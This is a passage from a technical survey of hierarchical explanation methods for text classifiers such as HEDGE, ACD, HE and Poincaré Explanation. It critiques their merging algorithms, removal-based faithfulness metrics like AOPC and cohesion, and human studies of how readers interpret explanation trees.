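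Probabilities cause problems here as well. In the invented text "charming, not bad, funny", "charming" and "funny" each add 2 to the positive logit, and "not bad" works as before. The HE score is 0.29 for "not" and "bad", but 0.76 for "not" paired with either "charming" or "funny", so HE would merge "not" with one of those two first. This is because the full text already has a positive probability of 0.995, which falls far only when the text loses two sources of positive evidence at once. With logits, "not" and "bad" would be the only pair of words with a nonzero score. Ju and colleagues define leave-one-out using the probability of the predicted class, so their HE trees may be misleading for very confident predictions.

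With LIME, HE never needs new samples. Ju and colleagues mask 2,000 copies of the text once. To score A with B removed, they drop the copies that contain B, about half of them, and fit the linear model again. Reusing the copies keeps random differences between samples from looking like interactions. There are two drawbacks:

- They stop after ten layers to save time, so a text of 20 words never becomes a single group.
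- Each layer has its own linear fits, and Ju and colleagues warn that scores from different layers aren't comparable. A reader can't conclude that a phrase became more positive when a word joined it, which is much of what a tree is for.

The leave-one-out version doesn't have this problem, and it needs a moderate amount of computation. Since the rest of the text stays visible, merging two groups leaves all the other pairs' scores unchanged, so each step needs scores only for the new group. The total is (n − 1)² scores, or 361 for 20 words. A program that stores every output should need fewer runs than Ju and colleagues estimate, because it already has the runs without A alone and without B alone. Each score then takes one new run, for a total of 382 runs.

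HE can't draw its result as an ordinary tree above the text, because the branches would cross. Ju and colleagues put the single-word scores in the bottom row, and each row above shows only the newly merged group, with its words in their original positions. For "A beguiling splash of pastel colors and prankish comedy from Disney", the groups grow like this:

| Merge | Group shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | beguiling … comedy |
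| 2 | beguiling splash … comedy |
| 3 | beguiling splash … prankish comedy |
| 4 | A beguiling splash … prankish comedy |
| 5 | A beguiling splash … colors … prankish comedy |

The remaining words then join one at a time. "Pastel colors" never appears as a group, so the display is closer to a ranking of words than to a hierarchy of phrases. Other examples have more structure. In one, "intense" joins "certainly", "should n't" joins "hurt", and then the two groups merge.

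### Poincaré Explanation and other fast methods

Poincaré Explanation (PE) also drops the connecting rule, but was designed for speed. Chen and colleagues, a different group from HEDGE's, begin with the vectors that the classifier computes for each token. They project these into hyperbolic space, where the room available grows so quickly with distance from the center that large trees fit with little distortion. PE uses two projections, and both require training:

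- The semantic projection places texts near a point that represents their class.
- The syntactic projection makes distances between words match their distances in a grammatical dependency tree, and makes a word's distance from the center match its depth in that tree.

PE then gives every pair of words a weight. The weight is low if the two words together contribute a lot to the prediction, lie close to each other in the semantic space and are near the top of the grammatical tree. PE links the pair with the lowest weight, puts the new group back in the queue and continues until all the words are connected.

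Chen and colleagues present this as finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total weight, in contrast to HE's greedy search. But the standard algorithms for finding a minimum spanning tree are also greedy. They are guaranteed to find the best tree when all the weights are known in advance, but the paper acknowledges that PE calculates some of its weights while building the tree.

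The paper's proof that the result is optimal also fails for three words. Its cost function multiplies each pair's weight by the size of the smallest group containing both words. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, linking the lowest-weight pair first costs 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17, while linking the highest-weight pair first costs only 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 15. The cost function was made for similarities, where a high number means that two words belong together, but in PE a low weight means that they do. The proof goes wrong because it leaves out part of the cost. PE's order of merging may still be sensible, but its cost function doesn't justify it.

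The way PE measures contributions is also questionable. The authors want Shapley values but use leave-one-out scores instead to save time. They argue that self-attention doesn't depend on word order, that a model trained on language can fill in blanks from context, and that large sets of words already include the contributions of smaller ones.

The point about order is mistaken, because the orders in a Shapley value are the orders in which we unmask words, and each word keeps its place in the text throughout. Filling in blanks doesn't help either, because if the model can predict a missing "not", leave-one-out gives "not" a score near zero, although the word may matter a great deal when less of the text is visible.

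In the running example, "bad" scores 0.45 by leave-one-out and 0.008 by its Shapley value. If two redundant words each raise the output from 0.50 to 0.88 alone, and to 0.98 together, each word scores 0.10 by leave-one-out and 0.24 by its Shapley value. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the words' effects add up, in which case the text doesn't need a hierarchical explanation. Leave-one-out is a legitimate score, but it should be labelled as leave-one-out.

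The syntactic projection brings back the problem with parsers. For "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", PE groups "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when the syntactic part has a weight of 0.5. Without it, a second "the" replaces "center". The first group looks better, but the improvement comes from a projection trained to reproduce parse trees, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier reached its answer. Chen and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues' correlations as a sign that syntax helps, but Jin and colleagues mainly compare ways of scoring phrases, not trees with and without syntax.

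PE is clearly fast. These are the average seconds it took to build a tree for one Yelp review:

| Classifier | HEDGE | HE with LIME | HE with leave-one-out | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.3 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| BERT-Large | 120.3 | 39.8 | 37.4 | 9.9 |
| Flan-T5-small | 37.8 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 1.1 |

For BERT, PE is about nine times as fast as HE with LIME (six times, according to the paper's text) and over 30 times as fast as HEDGE. With BERT-Large, it is only about four times as fast as HE. The HEDGE times may not apply to the published algorithm, since the paper's analysis assumes that HEDGE uses random sampling. PE also requires separate training of the projections for every new classifier, which is worthwhile for thousands of explanations of one model but not for a handful.

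HETSG, by Nie and colleagues, saves time by choosing a position in the text and then a direction. If "direction" means left or right, each step would compare only two candidates, much as ACD does when it extends a phrase, and the method would join only adjacent words. Nie and colleagues call the quality of the explanations "competitive", a more modest claim than the one they make about speed. They introduced their own metric for judging that quality.

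The fastest option uses no masking. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) takes the vectors from a transformer's last layer, measures the cosine similarity of every pair and repeatedly joins the two groups that contain the most similar pair of tokens. This needs only one run of the model, and distant words can join. In the resulting trees, related words merge into larger and larger groups, and the special token used for classification joins last. But similar vectors don't imply an interaction. "Awful" and "terrible" could have nearly identical vectors whether the classifier adds up their effects or treats one as redundant. The tree also has no scores for or against a class, so it shows how the model organizes the text more than why it predicted a label.

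### Choosing how to build the tree

The methods differ widely in how much they ask of the classifier. These counts are for a 20-word text, and assume that the program stores outputs where this helps:

| Method | Groups it can form | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | adjacent words | up to 2,668 |
| ACD | adjacent words | up to 210 CD scores |
| LS-Tree | phrases from the parse | up to 40 |
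| HE with leave-one-out | any words | 382 |
| HE with LIME | any words | 2,000 |
| PE | any words | at least 191, plus training |

Splitting makes most sense when the question is about large parts of a text, such as which half of a review drives the prediction. It also suits phrases like "waste of good", whose key words have a neutral word between them.

Merging is better for finding short phrases if the interaction score is computed with most of the text visible, as in HE with leave-one-out. ACD is a good choice for an LSTM or CNN when the model's internal activations are available, ideally with the added word's score subtracted as well. A parser's tree is best kept for comparing several models on the same phrases.

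We can test whether to drop the connecting rule before building the tree. The first step of HE with leave-one-out scores all 190 pairs of words in a 20-word text, using 211 runs. If the words in the strongest pairs are adjacent or only a few words apart, keeping the rule does little harm and makes the tree easier to read. If they are far apart or in different sentences, a tree of adjacent spans will hide these pairs. Logits are safer than probabilities for this check.

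Without the adjacency rule, explanations are harder to read. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of PE with HE, HE groups "delightful" with "in", from "uses stereotypes in a delightful blend". The classifier may respond to that pair, but the two words don't form a phrase, so a reader has to go back to the sentence to work out what the pair might mean.

For tasks with two input texts, a compromise is to build ordinary spans within each text and then look for interactions between spans from different texts. With five spans in each text, there are only 25 pairs to score. Ju and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would let a reader see "don't know" and "know exactly" as whole phrases connected by a line.

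## Testing trees against single-token attribution

The usual way to test an explanation is to remove the words it scores highest and measure how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If the classifier relies on those words, the drop should be large. Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE with two metrics of this kind and added a third for phrases.

### What the three scores measure

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-scored k% of the words. The log-odds score puts padding in place of the top-scored words and averages log(new probability / old probability), so lower is better. Despite its name, it uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. Here are both scores for the running example, "not bad film", with one word removed and assuming that deletion and padding have the same effect:

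| Ranking | Top word | Output without it | AOPC | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | not | 0.10 | 0.75 | −2.14 |
| Shapley value | not | 0.10 | 0.75 | −2.14 |
| HEDGE's margin score | film | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

HEDGE gets the lowest possible AOPC here, although its tree correctly keeps "not bad" together until the last cut. This is because Chen and colleagues rank only the single words in the bottom row of the tree. HEDGE computes each word's margin score by running the classifier on that word alone, so the score doesn't depend on where it cuts the text. A tree with random cuts would get the same AOPC and log-odds score. Both metrics therefore test only how well the margin score identifies influential words.

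The log-odds score gives more weight to extreme drops in probability than AOPC does. If one explanation lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.01 and another lowers it to 0.001, their AOPCs are almost equal (0.890 and 0.899), but their log-odds scores are −4.5 and −6.8. A few texts with extreme drops can therefore dominate the average log-odds score.

*ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, separates two questions that a removal test can ask. In *ERASER* (2019), comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the important words are missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A good explanation has a high first number and a low second one. For the three pairs in the running example, they are:

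| Pair | Fall when removed | Fall when only the pair remains |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| not, film | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| bad, film | 0.45 | 0.75 |

"Not bad" is the best pair to keep for preserving a positive prediction, but the worst to remove for lowering it. Removing both words leaves the classifier with little evidence, so its output returns to about neutral. Removing only "not" lowers the positive score further, because the remaining "bad" reverses the sentiment. AOPC measures only the effect of removing words, so it can penalize an explanation for treating a negated phrase as a unit.

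The third score, the cohesion score, does use the spans in the tree. Chen and colleagues take the highest-scored span, remove its words and put them back one at a time at random positions. The score is the average fall in probability over 100 shuffles per text. For the span "not bad" in "not bad film", all six orders of the three words are equally likely. If the probability is 0.85 for the original order, 0.82 for "film not bad" and about 0.33 on average for the other four, the average over all six is 0.50 and the cohesion score is 0.35.

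The cohesion score measures how much the classifier depends on word order, which isn't the same as interaction. A classifier that ignored word order would score zero for every span, even if "not" reversed the effect of "bad". When a span's words are put back into the text, they can also land inside other phrases and break those up. Shuffling a long span disturbs more of the text, so a method that gives its highest scores to long spans has an advantage. In their study with human readers, Chen and colleagues limited spans to five words because the top spans could be very long, but they mention no limit for the cohesion score. They also didn't shuffle random spans of the same length for comparison.

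### HEDGE's own results

Chen and colleagues trained an LSTM, a CNN and BERT on two sets of film reviews, the short ones in SST-2 and the long ones in IMDB. BERT was the most accurate, at 92.4% on SST-2 and 93.0% on IMDB. The table gives the AOPC after deleting 20% of the words:

| Method | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, CNN | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
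| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

KernelSHAP, like SampleShapley, estimates Shapley values. HEDGE came first in all six columns and on the log-odds score. Its lead over the next best method was 0.056 for BERT on IMDB but only 0.007 to 0.019 in the other five columns, and Chen and colleagues give no margins of error.

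AOPC and log-odds sometimes rank the other methods differently. For BERT on SST-2, leave-one-out had a higher AOPC than every Shapley method, but its log-odds score of −0.723 was worse than all of theirs. Chen and colleagues also found that leave-one-out could beat HEDGE when they removed a smaller share of the words. They suspect this is because leave-one-out picks single keywords by the same criterion that the test uses.

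These results support the margin score as a cheap way to find influential words. For that purpose nobody needs the tree.

The evidence for the spans is much thinner. The only other method in the cohesion test was ACD, and only on the LSTM:

| Method and model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

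Shuffling the words in the top span lowered the LSTM's confidence on SST-2 by two percentage points when HEDGE chose the span and by one and a half when ACD did. Neither method found phrases whose word order mattered much to this LSTM. Chen and colleagues take the larger drops for BERT as a sign that it makes more use of context, which is plausible but isn't evidence about the quality of HEDGE's trees.

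### A second comparison, and the conflict over LIME

Ju and colleagues (2023) compared HEDGE with their own method, HE, which can merge any two groups of words, adjacent or not. They explained BERT's predictions on SST-2 and on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Their version of AOPC does test groups. It removes whole groups in order of score, starting with the highest, and skips any group that would exceed the allowance. With a 20% allowance, a 20-word text can lose one group of four words, for example, or two groups of two.

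The table gives AOPC in percentage points. The last column averages the eight results from removing 10% or 20% of the words, by deletion or by padding, on each of the two datasets.

| Method | SST-2, 20% deleted | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 39.0 | 61.1 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 42.0 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 55.8 | 78.9 | 62.5 |
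| HE with leave-one-out | 56.3 | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| HE with LIME | 61.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

HEDGE's lead over leave-one-out is small again. But LIME, which was by far the worst method for BERT in the HEDGE paper, beats HEDGE here by almost eight points. Both teams explained a BERT classifier on SST-2 and deleted 20% of the words, so their settings are worth comparing:

| Setting or result | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
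|---|---|---|
| Reviews | test set (1,821) | development set (872) |
| BERT's accuracy | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| LIME's masked copies per text | not stated | 2,000 |
| LIME's kernel width | not stated | 25 |
| AOPC, leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.420 |
| AOPC, HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| AOPC, LIME | 0.134 | 0.558 |

The two studies report similar results for leave-one-out and HEDGE, but their LIME results differ by a factor of four. This suggests that the discrepancy comes from how the teams ran LIME rather than from the classifiers or the reviews. Nobody has rerun the two set-ups side by side, so the cause is unknown.

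Ju and colleagues favored LIME in one respect, by reporting its best result out of ten runs, although another part of their appendix says they averaged three runs for methods that use sampling. But choosing the best run can't explain the whole gap. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2022, LIME had a lower average of 56.2 but still scored 49.7 with 20% of SST-2 words deleted.

In a third study, Hase and colleagues compared ways of scoring words for BERT on six datasets, and LIME performed best. On SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, removing LIME's top words lowered the output by 82 points, compared with 34 for integrated gradients, which scores words from the model's gradients. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that LIME can't fully explain BERT is therefore unlikely to hold as a general rule, and the large win over LIME is the weakest part of HEDGE's results for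 BERT.

HE with LIME has its own advantage, because it scores words separately at each of up to ten layers and Ju and colleagues report the layer that does best on the test. To make the comparison fair, they chose LIME's best run out of ten, but choosing the best layer probably helps more, since the layers contain different groups and the runs differ only by chance. HE's six-point lead over LIME is also about the same size as the unexplained rise in LIME's average between the two versions of the paper.

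### Does the shape of the tree matter?

To find out, we have to change how the method forms groups while keeping the way it scores them. Ju and colleagues did this with the leave-one-out version of HE, comparing three rules for merging:

- Free merging joins the two groups that interact most, wherever they are.
- Adjacent merging joins the two neighboring groups that interact most.
- Random merging ignores interactions.

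Free merging did best on both datasets, followed by adjacent merging, and both beat plain leave-one-out. Random merging was slightly better than leave-one-out on SST-2 and barely better on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest that in a short review, even random groups have a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination. The 2022 version measured the classifier's accuracy after padding the top-scored words and found the same order.

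This is better evidence for trees than any of HEDGE's results. Random merging produces as many groups as free merging, so the gains must come from which groups are formed rather than from having extra groups to choose from.

Scoring words as a group can help when they are redundant. In "awful terrible film", leave-one-out gives "awful" and "terrible" only 0.10 each, so it may rank both below some other word. But removing both lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.50, so the pair scores 0.48 and ranks first.

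The test still favors this version of HE, because a group's leave-one-out score is the fall in the output when padding replaces the group, which is also what AOPC with padding measures. If one group uses the whole allowance, its score equals the text's AOPC. Free merging also has more pairs to choose from than adjacent merging, so some of its lead may come from a wider search for damaging removals. The experiment shows that interactions help HE find such removals, but not that they give readers a more accurate picture of the classifier.

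Poincaré Explanation (PE), which builds its tree from trained projections of the classifier's word vectors, has the largest reported advantage. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it with BERT on three datasets. The table covers two of them, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and TREC questions, which the classifier sorts into six types. All figures are AOPCs for removing 20% of the words.

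| Method | Rotten Tomatoes, deleted | Rotten Tomatoes, padded | TREC, deleted | TREC, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| HEDGE | 0.134 | 0.194 | 0.079 | 0.101 |
| HE with LIME | 0.195 | 0.193 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 0.121 | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| PE | 0.352 | 0.313 | 0.220 | 0.174 |

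On the third dataset, Yelp reviews, PE scored 0.138 with 20% of the words deleted and HE with LIME scored 0.075.

These figures don't test PE's tree either. PE ranks single words by their leave-one-out scores minus two weighted penalties, one based on the word's distance from the point that represents the predicted class and the other on its depth in the grammatical tree. The researchers chose the weights by trying a range of values. With both weights at zero, the ranking would be plain leave-one-out, which the tables don't include. The ablation study removes each part of the score in turn but never both penalties together. It found that the leave-one-out part matters most, which makes the missing comparison more important.

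The scores of the other methods are also surprisingly low. HE with leave-one-out scored 0.563 on SST-2 in the HE paper but only 0.117 here, although the texts are similar because SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. The classifiers and settings differ, but PE's best result is well below the HE paper's result for HE.

### Does a removal test favor methods that remove words?

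Members of the HE team had criticized AOPC, the test they later used, a year before they published HE's first version. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that AOPC is itself a way of scoring words. If we delete a single word, AOPC equals that word's leave-one-out score. The test therefore measures how closely a method agrees with leave-one-out, and calling the result faithfulness assumes that leave-one-out is right.

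They showed how much this matters with BERT on SST-2. Their three methods were leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg, which scores a word by replacing it with BERT's own suggestions for the gap. They changed 20% of the words in different ways:

| Test | Better score | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, words deleted | higher | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| AOPC, words replaced by BERT's suggestions | higher | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
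| Area under the curve, words deleted | lower | 0.526 | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Area under the curve, words replaced | lower | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.617 |
| AOPC, unimportant words padded | higher | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

The area under the curve is the area below a plot of the probability as more words change. Leave-one-out performs best in both tests that delete words, and Marg performs best in both that replace them. HEDGE comes last in all four. It performs best only when the test pads the words that a method rates as unimportant, where a high score apparently means that the prediction stays the same.

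Besides changing the replacement, the last test measures sufficiency, which is whether the important words are enough by themselves. The margin score in HEDGE measures the same property for a single span, so HEDGE's win on this test is no surprise. The first four tests don't prove that HEDGE is a bad method, since they measure something the margin score wasn't designed to measure.

Whether HEDGE beats leave-one-out varies between papers, even on the same test. Three papers tested both methods with BERT on SST-2 by deleting 20% of the words. HEDGE scored higher than leave-one-out in its own paper (0.479 vs. 0.464) and in Ju and colleagues' 2023 paper (0.441 vs. 0.420), but lower in the study of logic traps (0.466 vs. 0.541).

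Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to rank methods. In 2023 they still used AOPC because there was no standard alternative. They acknowledged that it tends to favor methods like leave-one-out, and tested both deletion and padding to make an unfair comparison less likely.

Hase and colleagues take the nearly opposite view that if a good explanation is a set of words whose removal changes the prediction, we may as well search for that set directly. They gave every method about 1,000 runs of the classifier per text. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, removing LIME's top words lowered the output by 52 points. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, lowered it by 56, and a more careful search lowered it by 73. LIME beat random search on three of the five datasets in the main comparison, but only the careful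 search beat it consistently.

I find the first view more convincing for someone choosing an explanation to show a reader. -->

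## Reading a tree and what it does for readers

A faithful tree is useful only if people read it correctly. The tree for a 20-word review has 39 spans, most of which matter little to the prediction.

Papers use colors in opposite ways, so readers need to check the color key first. Singh and colleagues' film-review trees for ACD use blue for positive sentiment and red for negative, while Jin and colleagues do the reverse. HEDGE's margin score measures support for the predicted class, so if the classifier rates a review as negative, "awful" gets a positive score.

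### When a phrase and its parts disagree

The most informative place in a tree is often where the score changes sign. In the running example, the blank-corrected scores are −0.10 for "not", −0.40 for "bad" and 0.30 for "not bad". Two negative numbers can't add up to a positive one, so the words must interact.

If a phrase's score has the opposite sign from only one of its parts, adding the parts' scores may be enough to explain it. In HEDGE's tree for "a waste of good performance", for example, the negative phrase "waste of good" joins "waste" to the positive "of good". The phrase could be negative even if "waste" does not reverse "of good". If "waste" scored −0.40 and "of good" scored 0.15, the phrase would score −0.25 with no interaction.

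The same doubt applies to an example that Singh and colleagues use to show how ACD can diagnose errors. An LSTM wrongly gave a positive rating to "a great ensemble cast can't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The tree correctly scores "a great ensemble cast" as positive and the phrase from "n't lift" to the end as negative. The error appears only when the two phrases join. Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has learned a positive interaction between them.

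The signs alone don't show this. If the phrases scored 3 and −2 in logits, their sum would be 1, which is already positive. The LSTM's mistake would then be to give too much weight to the cast or too little to the criticism. A joint score well above 1 would point to a real interaction. A developer needs to know which it is, because overrating a great cast would affect many other reviews. The tree is still useful because it shows that the LSTM gets both phrases right separately.

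A phrase's raw margin score can differ in sign from the scores of both its parts even when the parts don't interact. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a blank text a probability of 0.80 for the predicted class, and each of two words lowers it by 0.20. Each word alone has a probability of 0.60 and a margin score of 0.20, but together they have a probability of 0.40 and a margin score of −0.20. Readers can check for an interaction by subtracting the blank text's margin score from each of these scores, then subtracting the words' corrected scores from the phrase's. Here the result is zero because the words' effects only add.

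Printing the signed interaction at each join would save readers this work. *FINCH* (2025), which describes a tool for displaying interactions, reports from consultations with three machine learning experts that such experts prefer to see whether each feature or interaction contributes positively or negatively.

A phrase's score can also be the opposite of the prediction for the whole text. Jin and colleagues show a review that BERT rates as negative, in which SOC gives "a breath of fresh air" a positive score. This suggests that BERT usually treats the phrase as praise. It doesn't show how much the phrase affected the prediction for this review, because SOC averages over other contexts.

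### Phrases that stay whole

HEDGE cuts the weakest interaction first, so if a phrase survives many cuts, the classifier should be combining its words. Chen and colleagues show trees for BERT and an LSTM on a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT rates the review correctly and its tree keeps the phrase together, while the LSTM rates the review as negative and its tree splits the phrase.

BERT may have learned this negation while the LSTM hasn't, but two models that handled the phrase identically could also produce these trees. The trees explain opposite predictions, and HEDGE's signed rule tends to keep "not" and "bad" together when the prediction is positive and separate them when it is negative. For a fair comparison, we would build both trees for the same class.

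Knowing how often phrases survive by chance also helps readers. An eight-word text has seven gaps between words. If the cuts came in random order, a particular three-word phrase would stay whole until the last two cuts in 1 of 21 cases. The text contains six three-word phrases, so one of them would survive that long in 6 of 21 cases. A surviving phrase is therefore much better evidence if the reader had a reason to look for it beforehand. The interaction scores of the cuts, if the program saves them, are even better evidence.

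### When the top span is most of the review

The span with the highest margin score is often too long to be a useful explanation, because adding neutral words barely lowers the score and adding supporting words can raise it. In the running example, the whole text scores 0.70 and "not bad" scores 0.60. In a long review, the top span may contain most of the text, so the reader learns little more from it than from the prediction.

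A more useful span is the shortest one that keeps most of the whole text's blank-corrected score. "Not bad" keeps 0.30 of 0.35, or 86%. The reader should then check whether another span elsewhere also keeps most of the score. If a long review has a probability of 0.98, each half alone has 0.95 and a blank text has 0.50, each half keeps 0.45 of 0.48, or 94%. Presenting either half as the reason for the prediction would then be misleading.

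Another option is to compare only spans of equal length. Singh and colleagues did this by building ACD trees for the SST validation reviews and averaging each phrase's score over all its occurrences. The most negative longer phrases included "ultimately a pointless endeavour", and the most negative single words included "nowhere", "grotesque" and "sleep". "Sleep" isn't generally negative, so such lists can reveal associations that a model has learned from film reviews.

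### How people misread colored words

Readers don't judge a word's importance by its color alone. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), 50 crowd workers saw reviews with randomly colored words and rated a given word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. Other factors also affected the 7,500 ratings. For example, people may rate longer words as more important.

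Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with 100 crowd workers and 150 sentences from Wikipedia to test whether a word's color affects how important its neighbor seems, such as "New" next to "York". With random colors, a strongly colored word on the left could make its neighbor seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, and less important if they didn't. With colors from estimated Shapley values, the effects inside phrases came from the word on the right, which could make its neighbor seem either more or less important.

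Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep using word-level colors. A tree might help, because it gives "New York" its own score and color. But they didn't test trees, and a tree also puts colored blocks side by side, so readers may misjudge phrases in the same way.

### What the studies of trees measured

Three of the papers that introduced these methods include a study with people:

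| Method | Participants | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 11 graduate students | Trees, and scores from three other methods | Picked the more accurate of two models; ranked explanations by trust |
| SOC and SCD | Number not given | Trees with scores from four methods | Ranked explanations by trust |
| HEDGE | 9 crowd workers | One phrase of at most five words | Guessed the model's prediction |

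The ACD study is the most informative. All eleven students had taken a class in machine learning. Singh and colleagues made a worse version of each model by scrambling some of its weights. For film reviews, they scrambled 25% of the LSTM's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of two predictions from both models, and each model was right about one of the two, so students couldn't choose a model by counting its correct answers. Each student answered three questions for every combination of method and dataset, 36 in all.

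On film reviews, only ACD and plain CD did better than guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and leave-one-out was statistically significant, but its lead over CD wasn't. On handwritten digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods. On photographs, it was the only method to do better than guessing, but its leads over the others weren't significant at the usual level (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15).

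The comparison with CD matters most. CD supplies the word scores in the bottom row of an ACD tree, so this comparison comes closest among these studies to measuring what the phrases add. With 11 students answering three questions, there were only 33 answers per method on film reviews, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. All the students also saw the same three sets of examples. Scrambled weights are an unusual flaw, and the results may not apply to a model that has learned a shortcut, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting".

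*Conversational Explanations* (2025), a study of how to explain AI to non-experts, also asks people to choose the better model. It uses this task to test whether people understand an explanation, provided the explanation contains information that helps with the choice. So if students fail the task, we can't tell whether they misread the tree or the tree didn't show the difference between the models.

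For the trust question, the students ranked four explanations of the same prediction. ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three methods on film reviews and photographs (p < 0.005), but on digits it ranked significantly higher than only leave-one-out. Students were asked to give 1 to the most trustworthy explanation, but higher numbers are better in the published averages, so Singh and colleagues presumably reversed the scale.

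On film reviews, the tree increased trust compared with CD's word scores, but there is no clear evidence that it helped the students judge the models. Every prediction in the trust question was correct and came from the better model, so more trust was appropriate, but the study can't show whether a tree would also make people trust a wrong prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even incorrect ones.

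Jin and colleagues used the same kind of trust ranking. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked highest, significantly above both CD and feeding the model the phrase alone (p < 10⁻⁶).

On film reviews, all four methods used the same tree from a parser, so participants compared the scores, not the tree shapes. They may have preferred scores that matched their own reading of the phrases. As with the correlations, such a preference would count against a faithful method if the classifier had learned something odd.

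In the HEDGE study, workers tried to guess the model's prediction for 100 film reviews. These are the shares of guesses that matched the LSTM's prediction:

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| ACD | 0.68 |

With 100 reviews, each figure could have a standard error of up to three to five points. HEDGE's lead over LIME may therefore be due to chance, while its lead over ACD is probably real. For BERT, HEDGE's share was only 0.75. BERT may rely on phrases that people don't recognize as positive or negative, or the margin score may pick poor phrases for BERT. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

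The workers never saw a tree, so the result doesn't show whether people can follow one. The task also suits the margin score unusually well, because HEDGE picks a phrase that the classifier would put firmly in the predicted class if it saw nothing else, and the workers also had to classify the phrase alone.

A method could even do well on this test without examining the classifier. A program could take the predicted label and use a list of positive and negative words to find the word in the review that most obviously matches it, and people would nearly always guess the label correctly. A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would do badly, because nobody would guess "atheism" from the word "Posting". The test shows that HEDGE's phrases make sense to people as evidence for the predicted class, which is useful, but it doesn't show why the model chose that class.

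### Newer studies with readers

Ju and colleagues did no human evaluation of HE, their method for joining words that aren't adjacent. They argued that a reliable study would have to be very large and would cost more than they could afford, so they posted all their explanations online instead. Their work therefore doesn't show whether people can understand groups such as "beguiling … comedy", which don't form ordinary phrases.

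More recent studies cover phrases but not interaction trees. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners about explanations of news summaries. Of the practitioners, 56.2% preferred a mixture of sentences and shorter phrases to highlighted sentences alone, but this was not significantly more than half.

Participants in the same survey compared two measures of how the summary changes when parts of the article are missing. One uses the log-probability of the original summary, and the other uses the similarity between the old and new summaries. Significantly more people thought the similarity version explained the model better, although the automatic tests showed no such advantage. The paper cautions that the survey measured perceptions, not fidelity.

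Boyle and colleagues tested CafGa, which lets users choose their own word groups, by having six people with machine learning experience and four novices make explanations with it. On a seven-point scale, the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the language model but only 3.0 for ease of use. Four other experts then compared these explanations with those of two automatic methods. They chose the human-made version as most helpful 64% of the time, against 28% for MExGen (the method from the survey of 88 practitioners) and 8% for PartitionSHAP, whereas random choice would give each a third.

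This is encouraging for phrases that people select, but an algorithm selects the phrases in a tree. Sun compared such explanations with human annotations for tasks where the classifier reads two texts. For BERT on SNLI, the best agreement on which spans belong together was 57.40% (average precision). Agreement on which individual words matter was notably higher. An algorithm can therefore find the words people consider important and still connect them in ways people find strange.

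A study has to ask questions with right answers to test understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) does this for a model that scores applicants. Participants saw explanations of why an applicant called Alex received a score of 31, then said which three features mattered most and what Alex could change to get 50. They also predicted a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone, and said whether the explanation they had selected could answer each question.

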